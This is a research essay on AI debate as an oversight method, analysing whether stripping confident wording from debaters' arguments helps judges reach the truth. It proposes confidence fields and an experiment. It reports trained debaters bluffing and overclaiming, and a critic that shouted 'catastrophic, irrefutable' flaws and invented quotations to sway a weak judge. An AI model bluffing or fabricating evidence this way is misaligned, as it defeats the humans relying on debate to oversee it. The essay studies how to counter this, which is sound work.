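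Adding an opponent does not solve this by itself. Suppose both debaters know whether the antibiotic or the detergent caused the rash, and the judge can react to their words but can't check anything. Each debater can say the same things, with the same effect on the judge, whichever was the cause. In a zero-sum game, the chance of winning that each side can secure depends only on the available moves and their payoffs, so it is also the same in both cases, and the verdict cannot depend on the truth. To be useful, debate needs arguments that are easier to make for the true side, such as a quotation the judge can verify or a contradiction the judge can follow. Confident wording can stay informative only if those arguments make it riskier for a debater that is wrong.

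### Can an opponent make bluffing costly?

Economists have long known that a signal can remain fully informative if sending a strong one costs less for those who have more to report. In debate, the opponent could create such a difference by exposing false claims. Suppose a booster adds 10 points to a debater's chance of winning, but costs it 30 if the opponent then shows that the claim is false. If the debater thinks the claim has a chance q of being true, and the opponent exposes a false claim with probability c, the booster's average benefit in points is

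10 − 30c(1 − q).

| Chance that the opponent exposes a false claim | Benefit to a debater that is 95% sure | Benefit to a debater that is 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +9.7 | +7.0 |
| 50% | +9.3 | +2.5 |
| 80% | +8.8 | −2.0 |

With these numbers, the unsure debater stops using the booster only if the opponent exposes more than two-thirds of false claims. The 30-point penalty also assumes that the judge recognises a successful rebuttal and penalises the debater for the confident wording. Experiments on witnesses suggest that people do this when the error is an established fact. But an opponent can rarely prove before the verdict that a debater's whole answer is wrong, so the penalty is much better at keeping confidence informative for individual claims than for whole answers.

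*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) is an early study of what training against an opponent encourages. Copies of Llama-3-8B debated questions about short stories before a judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, which could read only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. The researchers generated pairs of alternative speeches and trained the model to favour the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward never used the correct answer.

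Training increased the number of quoted words in the debaters' speeches by 96 per cent. Quotations are harder to fake than a confident tone because they have to come from the story. When the researchers instead trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, it used fewer quotations and the judge became no more accurate. Its methods also transferred less well to a judge it had not trained with. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.51 for these models and 0.98 for the debaters. Training against an opponent seems to have encouraged the debaters to use evidence rather than exploit one judge's quirks.

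However, rebuttals added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were 77 per cent accurate after debates and 75 per cent accurate after reading two opposing cases written independently. They were also as accurate after single-turn debates, which allowed no rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. If rebuttals hardly affect judges' decisions, the risk of being rebutted does little to deter debaters from bluffing.

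Arnesen and colleagues did not measure tone, but they print a sample debate about whether a family is travelling as missionaries or to make money. Both trained debaters write that the story "explicitly" supports their side, so at least one of them is overclaiming. Each then accuses the other of misinterpreting a quotation. One transcript cannot show that training caused this, but it shows how both sides can use boosters like "explicitly", which then do not help the judge choose between them.

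The rise in accuracy also doesn't show that confident wording remained informative. Arnesen and colleagues point out that rewarding an easy strategy that persuades equally well for true and false claims should not make judges more accurate. But the extra quotations could have produced the whole gain even if tone no longer helped judges tell true claims from false ones.

Training may also end before debaters learn to bluff as much as they could. Arnesen and colleagues trained their model for two rounds and penalised it for drifting too far from its starting point, so it probably kept some habits from its earlier training. But models can also learn an easy way to gain an advantage during training, as Kenton and colleagues' critics did when they learned to write longer critiques. The small effect of making bets public in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* is little reassurance, because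 those models hadn't been trained to win.

### Is it harder to argue for something one does not believe?

Bluffing would matter less if debaters argued worse for answers they thought were false. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped every question on which rewording changed a model's view, leaving 145 of 300. Each model argued both sides of each remaining question against the others, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners.

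All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to prefer those that went against the model's belief. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Good presentation therefore didn't indicate that a debater believed its case, and it didn't win these debates.

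Carro and colleagues suggest that the better ratings may resemble a pattern in human deception, where lying takes more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate accounts. They also cite evidence that practice makes lying easier for people. They leave open whether practice has the same effect on models, but if it does, training debaters on both sides of many questions could reduce the advantage of arguing for what they believe.

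The advantage may also come partly from the judge. When both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same position on a question 84.5 per cent of the time, regardless of which debater defended it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own views substantially influenced its verdicts. Language models often share opinions, so a debater defending its own belief may often have been defending the judge's too. The experiment does not separate the effect of this agreement from the effect of better arguments.

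If sincere debaters do argue better, flattening would remove that advantage only if it comes from their tone rather than their reasons and evidence. Carro and colleagues did not measure confident wording, so their results do not show which it is. The debaters were also untrained, and because the questions had no correct answers, the study could not show whether the judge moved towards the truth.

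### Advisers who compete for clients

People who sell advice respond to competition much as the cheap-talk argument predicts. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which advisers tried to sell their judgements. Advisers were overconfident even when each was paired with a customer, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competing with one another made them more overconfident. Competition had the same effect in a further experiment where some advisers were better than others.

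*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a post on the blog Crossing Wall Street that reproduces a news report, describes an experiment of this kind by Moore. Participants paid advisers to help them guess people's weights, and could see how confident each adviser was before buying. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. Buyers learned to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

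Debate is closer to the competitive version of the experiments, because the judge chooses between two rivals. Unlike debaters, the advisers were free to choose their answers and had no opponent who could rebut them. The experiments support the prediction that competition inflates confidence, but they don't show how much good rebuttals would restrain it.

Reputation can restrain biased advice when clients use it to choose advisers. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports laboratory experiments in which clients did this, and advisers with a conflict of interest gave advice with little self-serving bias. When the researchers introduced disclosure, biased advice appeared in a form that clients found hard to detect. A debater would face a similar restraint if its identity and record carried over between debates and the true answers eventually came to light, but not if its reward came from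 a single verdict.

### Giving confidence less weight, but not none

The cheap-talk argument assumes that bluffing is free. If it becomes more costly as it grows, confidence keeps some of its value, and Frankel and Kartik work out how far a judge should discount it. In their model, each agent has a true quality η, which the decision-maker wants to estimate, and a gaming ability γ. The agent reports

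x = η + mβγ,

where β is the weight that the decision-maker puts on the report and m is how easy the report is to manipulate. In debate, η would be the confidence an honest debater would state, and γ its readiness to inflate that figure. The judge's estimate is βx plus a constant, which can correct for average inflation but not for differences between debaters. More weight on the report leads to more inflation.

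If η and γ are unrelated, the average squared error, as a share of the error from ignoring the report, is

(1 − β)² + k²β⁴.

Here k is m times the spread of γ divided by the spread of η, so a higher k means that manipulation distorts the reports more. The first term is the cost of using too little of the report, and the second is the cost of manipulation. Their own example has k = 1, and the formula also gives results for stronger manipulation:

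| How the judge treats stated confidence | Weight, k = 1 | Error, k = 1 | Weight, k = 3 | Error, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight, as if nobody inflated it | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 9.00 |
| No weight, as with flattening | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The weight that best fits debaters' current reports | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The best weight to commit to in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

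Flattening protects a judge who trusts confidence too much, and the protection is large when manipulation is strong. But a judge who discounts confidence sensibly always does better than one who never sees it. As manipulation becomes easier, the best weight to give confidence falls towards zero. In the limiting case, where debaters can bluff freely, flattening loses no useful information.

It is hard for the judge to keep to the best weight on expressed confidence, which is 0.59 when k = 1. If the judge uses that weight, debaters inflate their confidence less, and their reports become reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74. A judge that acts on this will raise its weight, debaters will inflate more, and the weight will settle at 0.68. Flattening prevents this by hiding the debaters' confidence from the judge. Only toning down strong words would not, because a judge who knew the rewriting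 rule could work out how confident the original wording was.

In Goltsman and colleagues' model, the best rule a decision-maker can commit to is another form of partial trust. It grants the informed party whatever value that party requests, up to a ceiling of 1 − b, where b is the party's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the judge would accept any stated probability up to 90 per cent and treat anything higher as 90 per cent. The average squared error is then 0.009, compared with 0.031 when the debater can say only "high" or "low" and 0.083 when the judge ignores the debater. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the best rule is to ignore the report.

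Both theoretical models simplify debate, and Frankel and Kartik's depends on agents differing in how much they inflate their reports. Two copies of one AI model might inflate equally, and a judge could then subtract the excess and lose nothing. But this fails near 100 per cent, because stated confidence can't go any higher. If every debater adds 15 points, 60 and 80 become 75 and 95, which the judge can still tell apart, but 90 and 95 both become 100. Frankel and Kartik show that such a limit can also justify giving a report less weight. This limit matters most for AI models that already state nearly 100 per cent confidence before any training to win.

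### When an unreliable messenger helps

An unreliable channel can convey more information than a reliable one. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. One player sends the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the other player knows which situation they are in, but if it doesn't, they can't tell whether it was lost or never sent. That doubt can make honest communication possible where a reliable messenger would not.

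The same logic could apply to a rewriter. Suppose a debater may mark a claim as certain, and the judge can accept the claim, check it or reject it. The debater knows whether the claim is true, which is equally likely either way. It wants to persuade the judge but also cares somewhat about accuracy, so it would rather have a false claim checked than accepted:

| Debater's payoff | Accept | Check | Reject |
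|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| The claim is false | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The judge gets 10 points for correctly accepting or rejecting a claim, zero for a wrong decision and 7 for checking, which is safe but takes time. If the debater marks only true claims, the judge accepts marked claims and rejects unmarked ones. A debater with a false claim then gets 1 point by marking it and zero by leaving it unmarked, so it marks the claim. Marks no longer separate true claims from false ones, so the judge checks every claim for 7 points each.

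Suppose the rewriter now deletes half the marks at random. An unmarked claim then has a one-in-three chance of being true. Rejecting it would earn the judge only 6.7 points on average, so the judge checks it instead. The debater now gets 2 points for leaving a false claim unmarked and an average of 1.5 for marking it, so it does better by being honest. The judge's average rises to 7.75 points. If the rewriter deleted every mark, as flattening does, the judge's average would return to 7.

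In Crawford and Sobel's setting, Blume and colleagues found that adding a little noise to a single direct message improves communication at almost every level of bias. Goltsman and colleagues derived limits on what any neutral mediator can achieve when the decision-maker is free to ignore its recommendation. If the bias is below 1/8, several rounds of direct conversation do as well as the best mediator. Between 1/8 and 1/2, a mediator does better, but only by adding randomness. A mediator that only relays or censors messages does not help, because the informed party could have left out the same information itself. By this standard, a rewriter that always deletes confidence cannot draw more information out of a single debater, although it can still protect a judge who misreads tone. Goltsman and colleagues note that censoring may help when both parties hold private information, because the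 mediator can then base what it censors on both reports.

No mediator helps when the bias exceeds 1/2. A mediator is no more useful with a debater that cares only about the verdict, because that debater prefers whichever message gives it the best chance of winning, true or false, even if some messages are lost. Noise can make such a debater more honest only if its reward also depends on something other than winning, such as a proper scoring rule.

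## Does flattening hurt honest, well-calibrated debaters?

Flattening hurts an honest debater most when it has strong evidence and its opponent is also honest, because the judge can no longer see which side has the better evidence. Against a bluffer, flattening helps honest debaters win more often, but it makes an unsure honest debater sound more certain than it is. In training, flattening removes the reward for bluffing but doesn't add one for calibration. No published experiment seems to have tested these effects by removing only expressed confidence from adversarial debates, so these conclusions are based on worked examples and related studies.

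### An honest debater against a bluffer

In the earlier example with two sincere debaters, 2,000 questions led to 750 debates, and a judge who sided with the more confident debater was right in 70 per cent of them. Now suppose one side always claims its evidence is 90 per cent reliable, even when the real figure is 60 per cent, while the other still reports honestly. The judge believes both and tosses a coin when they state the same figure.

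| Honest side's evidence | Bluffer's evidence | Debates | Honest side is right | Honest side wins | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 240 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 60% | 90% | 210 | 30 | 0 | 180 |
| 90% | 60% | 210 | 180 | 105 | 105 |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| All | | 750 | 375 | 150 | 450 |

The honest side is right in 50 per cent of the debates but wins only 20 per cent. The judge's accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent.

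Accuracy stays above chance because the honest side's admissions of doubt still inform the judge. When the honest side states 60 per cent, the bluffer is right in 300 of 450 debates. By admitting doubt, the honest debater helps the judge but loses debates. If the judge knew which side was bluffing, it could ignore that side's figure, back the honest side when it stated 90 per cent and oppose it when it stated 60. The judge would then be right in 525 debates, or 70 per cent, the same accuracy as with two honest debaters.

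Flattening restores even odds, so the honest side wins 375 debates instead of 150. But the judge now has nothing to go on and is right only half the time, which means 75 fewer correct verdicts. The effect on each debater depends on its evidence and its opponent:

| Debater | Opponent | How often it is right | Wins with tone left in | Wins after flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 90% evidence | Honest | 75% | 85% | 50% |
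| Honest, 60% evidence | Honest | 33% | 27% | 50% |
| Honest, 90% evidence | Bluffer | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Honest, 60% evidence | Bluffer | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Bluffer | Honest | 50% | 80% | 50% |

With flattening, an honest debater with strong evidence loses 35 points against an honest opponent. It gains nothing against a bluffer, because the bluffer was already claiming the same 90 per cent confidence. An honest debater with weak evidence gains against both opponents, but it is wrong two-thirds of the time, so most of its extra wins are mistakes by the judge. A higher win rate for honest debaters is therefore not an improvement in itself.

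Flattening can't improve accuracy in this example, because the judge learns nothing from the arguments, so a bluff can't override a correct judgement based on them. Suppose instead that the arguments would show the judge who is right in a random half of debates, but the judge follows the more confident debater whenever their stated confidence differs. Accuracy is then 81 per cent with two honest debaters and 70 per cent with one bluffer. Flattening makes it 75 per cent in both cases, because the judge then always uses the arguments and guesses only in the half of debates they don't settle. If no debate has more than one bluffer, flattening gives higher accuracy overall when more than about 55 per cent of debates have one.

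### Removing boosters, hedges or both

A rewriter might remove only boosters, only hedges, or both. Suppose the honest debater writes "possibly" when its evidence is 60 per cent reliable and "definitely" when it is 90 per cent reliable, while the bluffer always writes "definitely". The effect of each option depends on how the judge reads plain statements. People in one earlier study treated them almost like boosted ones, but a judge could also place them between boosted and hedged ones.

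| Words removed | Honest side's wins if plain text sounds as sure as boosted text | Honest side's wins if plain text sounds less sure than boosted text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Boosters only | 20% | 20% |
| Hedges only | 50% | 20% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

Removing only boosters does not help the honest side, because the judge still prefers the bluffer's plain assertions to the honest side's hedged ones. It may even hurt, since removing only the wrong side's boosters made all five judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* less accurate when the right answer was hedged. Removing only hedges gives the two sides even odds only if the judge treats plain and boosted statements alike.

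Removing hedges also makes an unsure debater appear to have claimed more than it did. In the rash example, the debater wrote that the fever "possibly" pointed to a drug reaction. An opponent who shows that a cold caused the fever refutes the flattened claim, but the original allowed for that. Suppose a debater makes four such claims, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of being true, and its opponent exposes half of all false claims. The chance that the opponent exposes at least one is 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 19 per cent if each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true. If the hedges remain, the judge can see that the debater had doubts. Flattening makes the same errors look like confident mistakes, which damaged witnesses' credibility more in the experiments described earlier.

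Flattening can also hurt honest debaters if the opponent reads the original text. The opponent can use the hedges to find and attack the weakest claims, while the judge sees only the unhedged versions. A fair procedure would give the opponent the same rewrite as the judge.

The damage may be small if judges pay little attention to rebuttals. In tests by Elasky and colleagues with three families of model, verdicts after full debates matched verdicts after opening statements alone on 94 to 99 per cent of questions. One judge, gpt-oss, verified claims itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when no critic took part, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when one did. But a judge that checks less when a critic is present might accept a false rebuttal of a true claim that was stated tentatively.

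Rewriters can remove hedges even when nobody asks them to. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news. A sixth model compared the certainty of each version with that of the original, and agreed with the average human rating better than a typical human rater did. Four of the five models strengthened 50 to 75 per cent of the findings that began with low certainty. The models weakened only 20 to 50 per cent of those that began with high certainty. A rewriter that handles tone carelessly is therefore likely to change an unsure debater's text more than a bluffer's.

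### How much honest hedging there is to lose

The sincere debaters in the example are well calibrated, but current models' unprompted hedges are a much weaker guide to whether their answers are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64.0 per cent were wrong, compared with 40.2 per cent of the unhedged ones.

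If two debaters, one right and one wrong, hedged independently at those rates, exactly one of them would hedge in about 30 per cent of debates. The debater who didn't hedge would be right in 72 per cent of those debates. A judge who sided with that debater, and guessed in all other debates, would be right about 57 per cent of the time. Removing the hedges would lose about seven correct verdicts in 100, compared with 20 in the sincere example. The loss would be smaller if both debaters tended to hedge on the same difficult questions.

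Models also often fail to hedge when they are plainly guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that didn't specify what they referred to, so a model had to choose a meaning before it could answer. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated the model's assumption or mentioned the missing context. Models hedged 27.3 per cent of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3 per cent for fully specified questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

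Models' numerical confidence is not reliably better. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studied cooperative debates and found correlations of only 0.024 to 0.166 between confidence and being right before the agents exchanged messages. In the most extreme case, a Ministral model averaged 98.1 per cent confidence on hard arithmetic problems but got 14.4 per cent right. Debate also made confidence less informative. After debating, one Llama model stated 7.4 points more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but the gap was 9.3 points when it revised its answers alone.

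For debaters like these, flattening removes little that a judge could use. It would remove more useful information from debaters that had learned to state their confidence accurately, so it matters whether flattening affects how likely debaters are to learn this.

### What winning teaches under each policy

A debater trained on flattened text receives the same reward however it expresses its confidence. This removes the incentive to bluff, but also the incentive to learn when to write "possibly". The debater's wording will mostly reflect its earlier training, which usually leaves models overconfident.

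A word limit could make this worse. Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques in proportion to how many words they ran over a limit. If such a limit applied to the original text, hedges would use up words without helping the debater, so training would slightly favour leaving them all out.

The debater would still gain from privately knowing which of its claims are strong. Suppose an unhedged claim adds 5 points to its chance of winning if it stands and costs 20 if the opponent shows that it is false. If the claim has a chance q of being true, and the opponent exposes a false claim with probability c, the average gain from including it is

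5 − 25c(1 − q).

When the opponent exposes half of all false claims, a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60 per cent likely to be true. When the opponent exposes 80 per cent, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. A debater could therefore learn to judge its own claims well and express that judgement by leaving out the doubtful ones. The judge would see fewer false claims, but would also miss weak evidence that an honest debater could have offered with a "possibly".

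Leaving expressed confidence in gives debaters a reason to choose their words carefully, but many judges reward the wrong wording. A debater trained with a judge like Llama-3-70B, which chose right answers less often when they were hedged, would learn to drop its hedges even when they were warranted.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found a similar effect outside debate. The experiment gave a model notes supporting wrong answers and varied only how firmly they were worded. Assertive wording raised the model's error rate by 16 points more than hesitant wording, and the gap was 27 points when the note also gave a false reason. The experiment tested only one model, which had no opponent to warn it about the note. A debater could still learn from such a reader that hesitant wording reduces its influence.

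Kenton and colleagues trained a critic under such pressure. Their default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution. The critic conceded often early in training but rarely later, and it ended up behaving the same way as a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution. In their blog post about the work, they describe a critic that used bold and capitals and told the judge that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

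Flattening would remove the bold, the capitals and the word "irrefutable", but it would not make the critic honest. It would leave concessions in place because they are part of the argument's content, so the critic would still lose by making one. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations, and a rewriter that preserves evidence would keep them. The judge was easily swayed in these debates, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the emphasis from the effect of the invented quotations.

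An opponent's reply can help a judge even when neither side argues in a measured way. When Kenton and colleagues let the solver reply in front of the weakened judge, the solver too used capitals and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply, and its verdicts tracked the correct answers better.

If judges punish hedges, flattening helps by removing the incentive to avoid them. But a judge that rewarded well-placed hedges could teach debaters to express uncertainty honestly, and flattening would prevent that. The scoring rule that Zhu and colleagues used does not depend on how a judge reacts to hedges.

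The lack of an incentive to express confidence accurately also matters after training. Kenton and colleagues plan to deploy only the solver's first answer, without the critic or any later turns. If the judge saw only flattened versions of those answers during training, users would still read the original wording, and the debates would have done nothing to make the confidence it expresses reliable.

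### An experiment that would isolate confidence

Each existing study leaves out part of the question. Liu and colleagues tried to keep certainty constant. Lin and Hooi removed confidence scores from cooperative debates but left hedges and boosters in the arguments.

*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) tested a similar change by hiding who was speaking in cooperative debates. The rate at which agents abandoned right answers generally fell more than the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. Flattening confidence could have a similar net benefit, but confidence may be a better indicator of whether a claim is true than the speaker's identity is.

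A direct test would take questions with known answers that the judge is unlikely to know already and prepare four versions of each debate:

| Version | Boosters and hedges | Confidence field | What comparing it with the version above would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Kept | No | – |
| Rewrite that keeps confidence markers | Kept | No | Other effects of rewriting, such as length and clarity |
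| Flattened text | Removed | No | The effect of removing confidence |
| Flattened text with a field | Removed | Yes | The effect of adding the field |

The experimenters need the rewrite that keeps confidence markers because a rewriter may also shorten an argument or make it clearer. Without it, they might credit flattening with an improvement that any good edit would have produced. They could add versions that remove only boosters or only hedges to test each change separately.

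The experimenters would run every version with two honest debaters and with one honest debater and one bluffer, who should argue for the right answer in half of the debates. To keep the arguments identical, they could ask the debating model how confident it is in each claim before it knows its side, then correct those figures using its past accuracy. They would add markers matching the corrected figures to the honest texts, and boosters to every claim in the bluffer's. The field would show the corrected figures for honest debaters and inflated ones for bluffers.

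The rewriting needs careful checks. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, but about 40 per cent of the rewrites still changed the certainty. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so a check of average certainty could miss them. Copying the original certainty markers into the rewrite and checking each claim would be safer. The experimenters should also rewrite each speech only once, from the original, because changes can accumulate. In Belem and colleagues' medical texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five.

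*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) provides a prompt for rating assertiveness from 0 to 1 and compares its ratings with human ones. Flattened speeches from both sides should score about the same. The prompt gives the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question, so it would need changing before use on debates.

The main outcomes would be the judge's accuracy, the judge's calibration and the honest side's win rate. To measure calibration, the experimenters would ask judges for a probability for each answer and calculate Brier scores from those probabilities. They should report the honest side's win rate separately for debates in which it was right and those in which it was wrong. In the worked example, flattening raises the rate from 30 to 50 per cent when the honest side is right and from 10 to 50 per cent when it is wrong, and a combined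 figure would hide the second increase.

Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent, with a two-sided 5 per cent test and an 80 per cent chance of success, requires about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

independent verdicts for each version. With four versions and two pairings of debaters, that makes 10,000 verdicts. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid each participant for about 15 minutes, this would cost $45,000 before bonuses and fees. Their study had 369 participants, and Carro and colleagues had 507 human judges across five experiments, so neither was large enough for a comparison of this kind.

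Several verdicts on one debate are not independent, because an unusually persuasive speech affects them all. If m people judge each debate and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the required number of verdicts grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five judges per debate and a correlation of 0.2, each version needs 2,250 verdicts. Repeated answers from one model are also likely to be correlated, so asking it eight times is not equivalent to using eight independent judges.

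Model judges allow a more efficient design, because the same model can judge two versions of a debate without the first affecting its verdict on the second. If flattening changed 10 per cent of its verdicts from wrong to right and 5 per cent from right to wrong, about 470 debates would be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to that judge.

These tests use fixed texts, so they can't show what debaters learn. To find out, researchers would have to train separate debaters under each policy and record their private confidence before and after training, as *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* recorded private bets. They could then check whether debaters trained on flattened text bluff less when a new judge reads their original words, and whether their private confidence still matches how often they are right. Flattening might still be worthwhile if it reduced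 accuracy on fixed texts but kept debaters from learning to bluff.

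## What should a separate confidence field contain?

A good confidence field would list an argument's main claims and give each one a rounded probability and a short account of the evidence behind it. The judge would read it alongside the flattened text. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a field in adversarial debate, so the case for this design rests on debate theory, experiments with readers, and the practice of intelligence analysts and climate scientists, who also have to tell readers how sure they are.

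### The procedure, with an example

1. The debater writes its argument and lists the main claims, each as one sentence that could turn out to be true or false.
2. It gives each claim a probability and a basis, meaning the evidence for the claim and the main reason to doubt it.
3. A rewriter flattens the argument and the wording of the basis, and copies the probabilities unchanged.
4. The judge and the opponent both receive the flattened text and the field.

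The basis needs flattening too, because a debater could otherwise write "an irrefutable record" there. For the debater that blames the antibiotic for the rash, the field might look like this:

| Claim | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The rash appeared after the first dose | 98% | The nurse recorded clear skin that morning |
| The family changed detergent weeks earlier | 95% | The family's own account, with no receipt |
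| A reaction to the drug caused the fever | 50% | Drug reactions can cause fever, but so can a cold, and nobody tested for one |

The judge can now see that the claim about the detergent depends on the family's memory, and may decide that 95 per cent is too high. The ambiguous "possibly" about the fever has become a claim that is either true or false, with a basis that explains the doubt.

The list should be short, or the judge will struggle to find the claims that matter. It can omit claims that neither side disputes. But a debater that chooses its own list may leave out its weakest claim, so the rules could let the opponent add a claim from the text.

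### Confidence in claims or in the whole answer

Confidence figures for each claim let a debater admit doubt without conceding the debate, but they can still miss something important, as OpenAI's 2019 debate experiments showed.

The rules that Barnes and colleagues used gave debaters no way to state a probability. Each argument consisted of two to four claims, and the opponent could object to any of them. The debater then conceded or challenged each objection, and the next round dealt with one of the objections it had challenged. A debater could therefore show doubt only by conceding, and its decision to concede depended on its chances of winning as well as on the truth. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better chance than that.

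In one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, the same researcher played both sides. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. The honest side was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step, and under the rules an argument with no visible flaw counted as correct. A confidence figure for each claim would not have helped much, since each step looked plausible. The honest side needed a place to state its confidence in the opponent's argument as a whole, such as "5 per cent likely to be right, faulty step unknown". A bluffer could write the same about a sound argument, so the judge should give such an entry little weight unless it includes a reason. The team later let debaters state probabilities and scored them with a proper scoring rule.

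### Before or after the debater knows its side

A confidence figure is less likely to be biased if the model gives it before learning its side, because the model does not yet have a case to defend. But the model cannot rate specific claims at that point, because they do not exist until the debaters have written their arguments.

Barnes and colleagues' method of cross-examination suggests a way around this. To stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous phrase meant, their rules let a debater question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made a statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot adapt its answers to it. A designer could likewise save a copy of the model before assigning sides, then ask it how likely each claim is to be true, without revealing which side made the claim. But this copy has not worked on the case and may miss evidence that the debater found.

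The same copy could estimate how likely each answer is to be right. These estimates would be useful for research but less suitable for the judge, who might simply adopt whichever answer the copy rated more likely. A supervisor who could rely on the model's opinion that way would not need the debate.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a similar reason for asking for estimates early. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down their own estimate before the discussion starts.

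### Fixed or open to revision

A debater should be able to lower its stated confidence when a rebuttal succeeds. Otherwise, the judge may see an outdated figure. But revision can also inflate confidence, as it did in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. In Ji's cooperative panel, however, the revised figures were slightly more informative than the first ones.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ICD 203), tells intelligence analysts to state whether a major judgement differs from earlier published ones and to explain what new information or reasoning changed it. A confidence field could likewise show the first figure, the revised one and the reason for the change. If the opponent produces a receipt showing that the family bought the detergent only the day before, the entry might read "95%, now 5%: dated receipt".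 A rise from 95 to 99 per cent with no new evidence would look suspicious.

### Words, numbers or both

Both ICD 203 and the IPCC guidance give ordinary words fixed meanings:

| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
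| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

An 85 per cent chance is "very likely" on the scale American intelligence analysts use, but "likely" on the IPCC's scale for climate science. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* presents the IPCC's scale alongside those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority, on which 85 per cent is also "likely". A language model has probably read documents that use several of these scales, so a confidence field that relied on words would have to specify one.

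A scale does little good if readers do not consult it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that conditions in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words, while others could click a link to the full scale, hover over a word to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the word.

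The researchers compared each participant's range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span the two ranges covered. If the official range is 5 to 20 per cent and a participant answers 1 to 15, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, or 53 per cent. The average overlap was 32 per cent for words alone and 66 per cent for ranges in brackets. The link and the hover text helped much less. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study of IPCC terms in which participants opened the linked scale only about one time in eight.

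This measure penalises readers for being precise. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75 per cent scores only 60 per cent, although the whole answer lies within the official 55 to 80. Mandel and Irwin therefore reanalysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), measuring the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official one. Agreement rose to 51 per cent for words alone, 60 per cent for the link or hover text, and 82 per cent for ranges in brackets, which still helped most by a similar margin.

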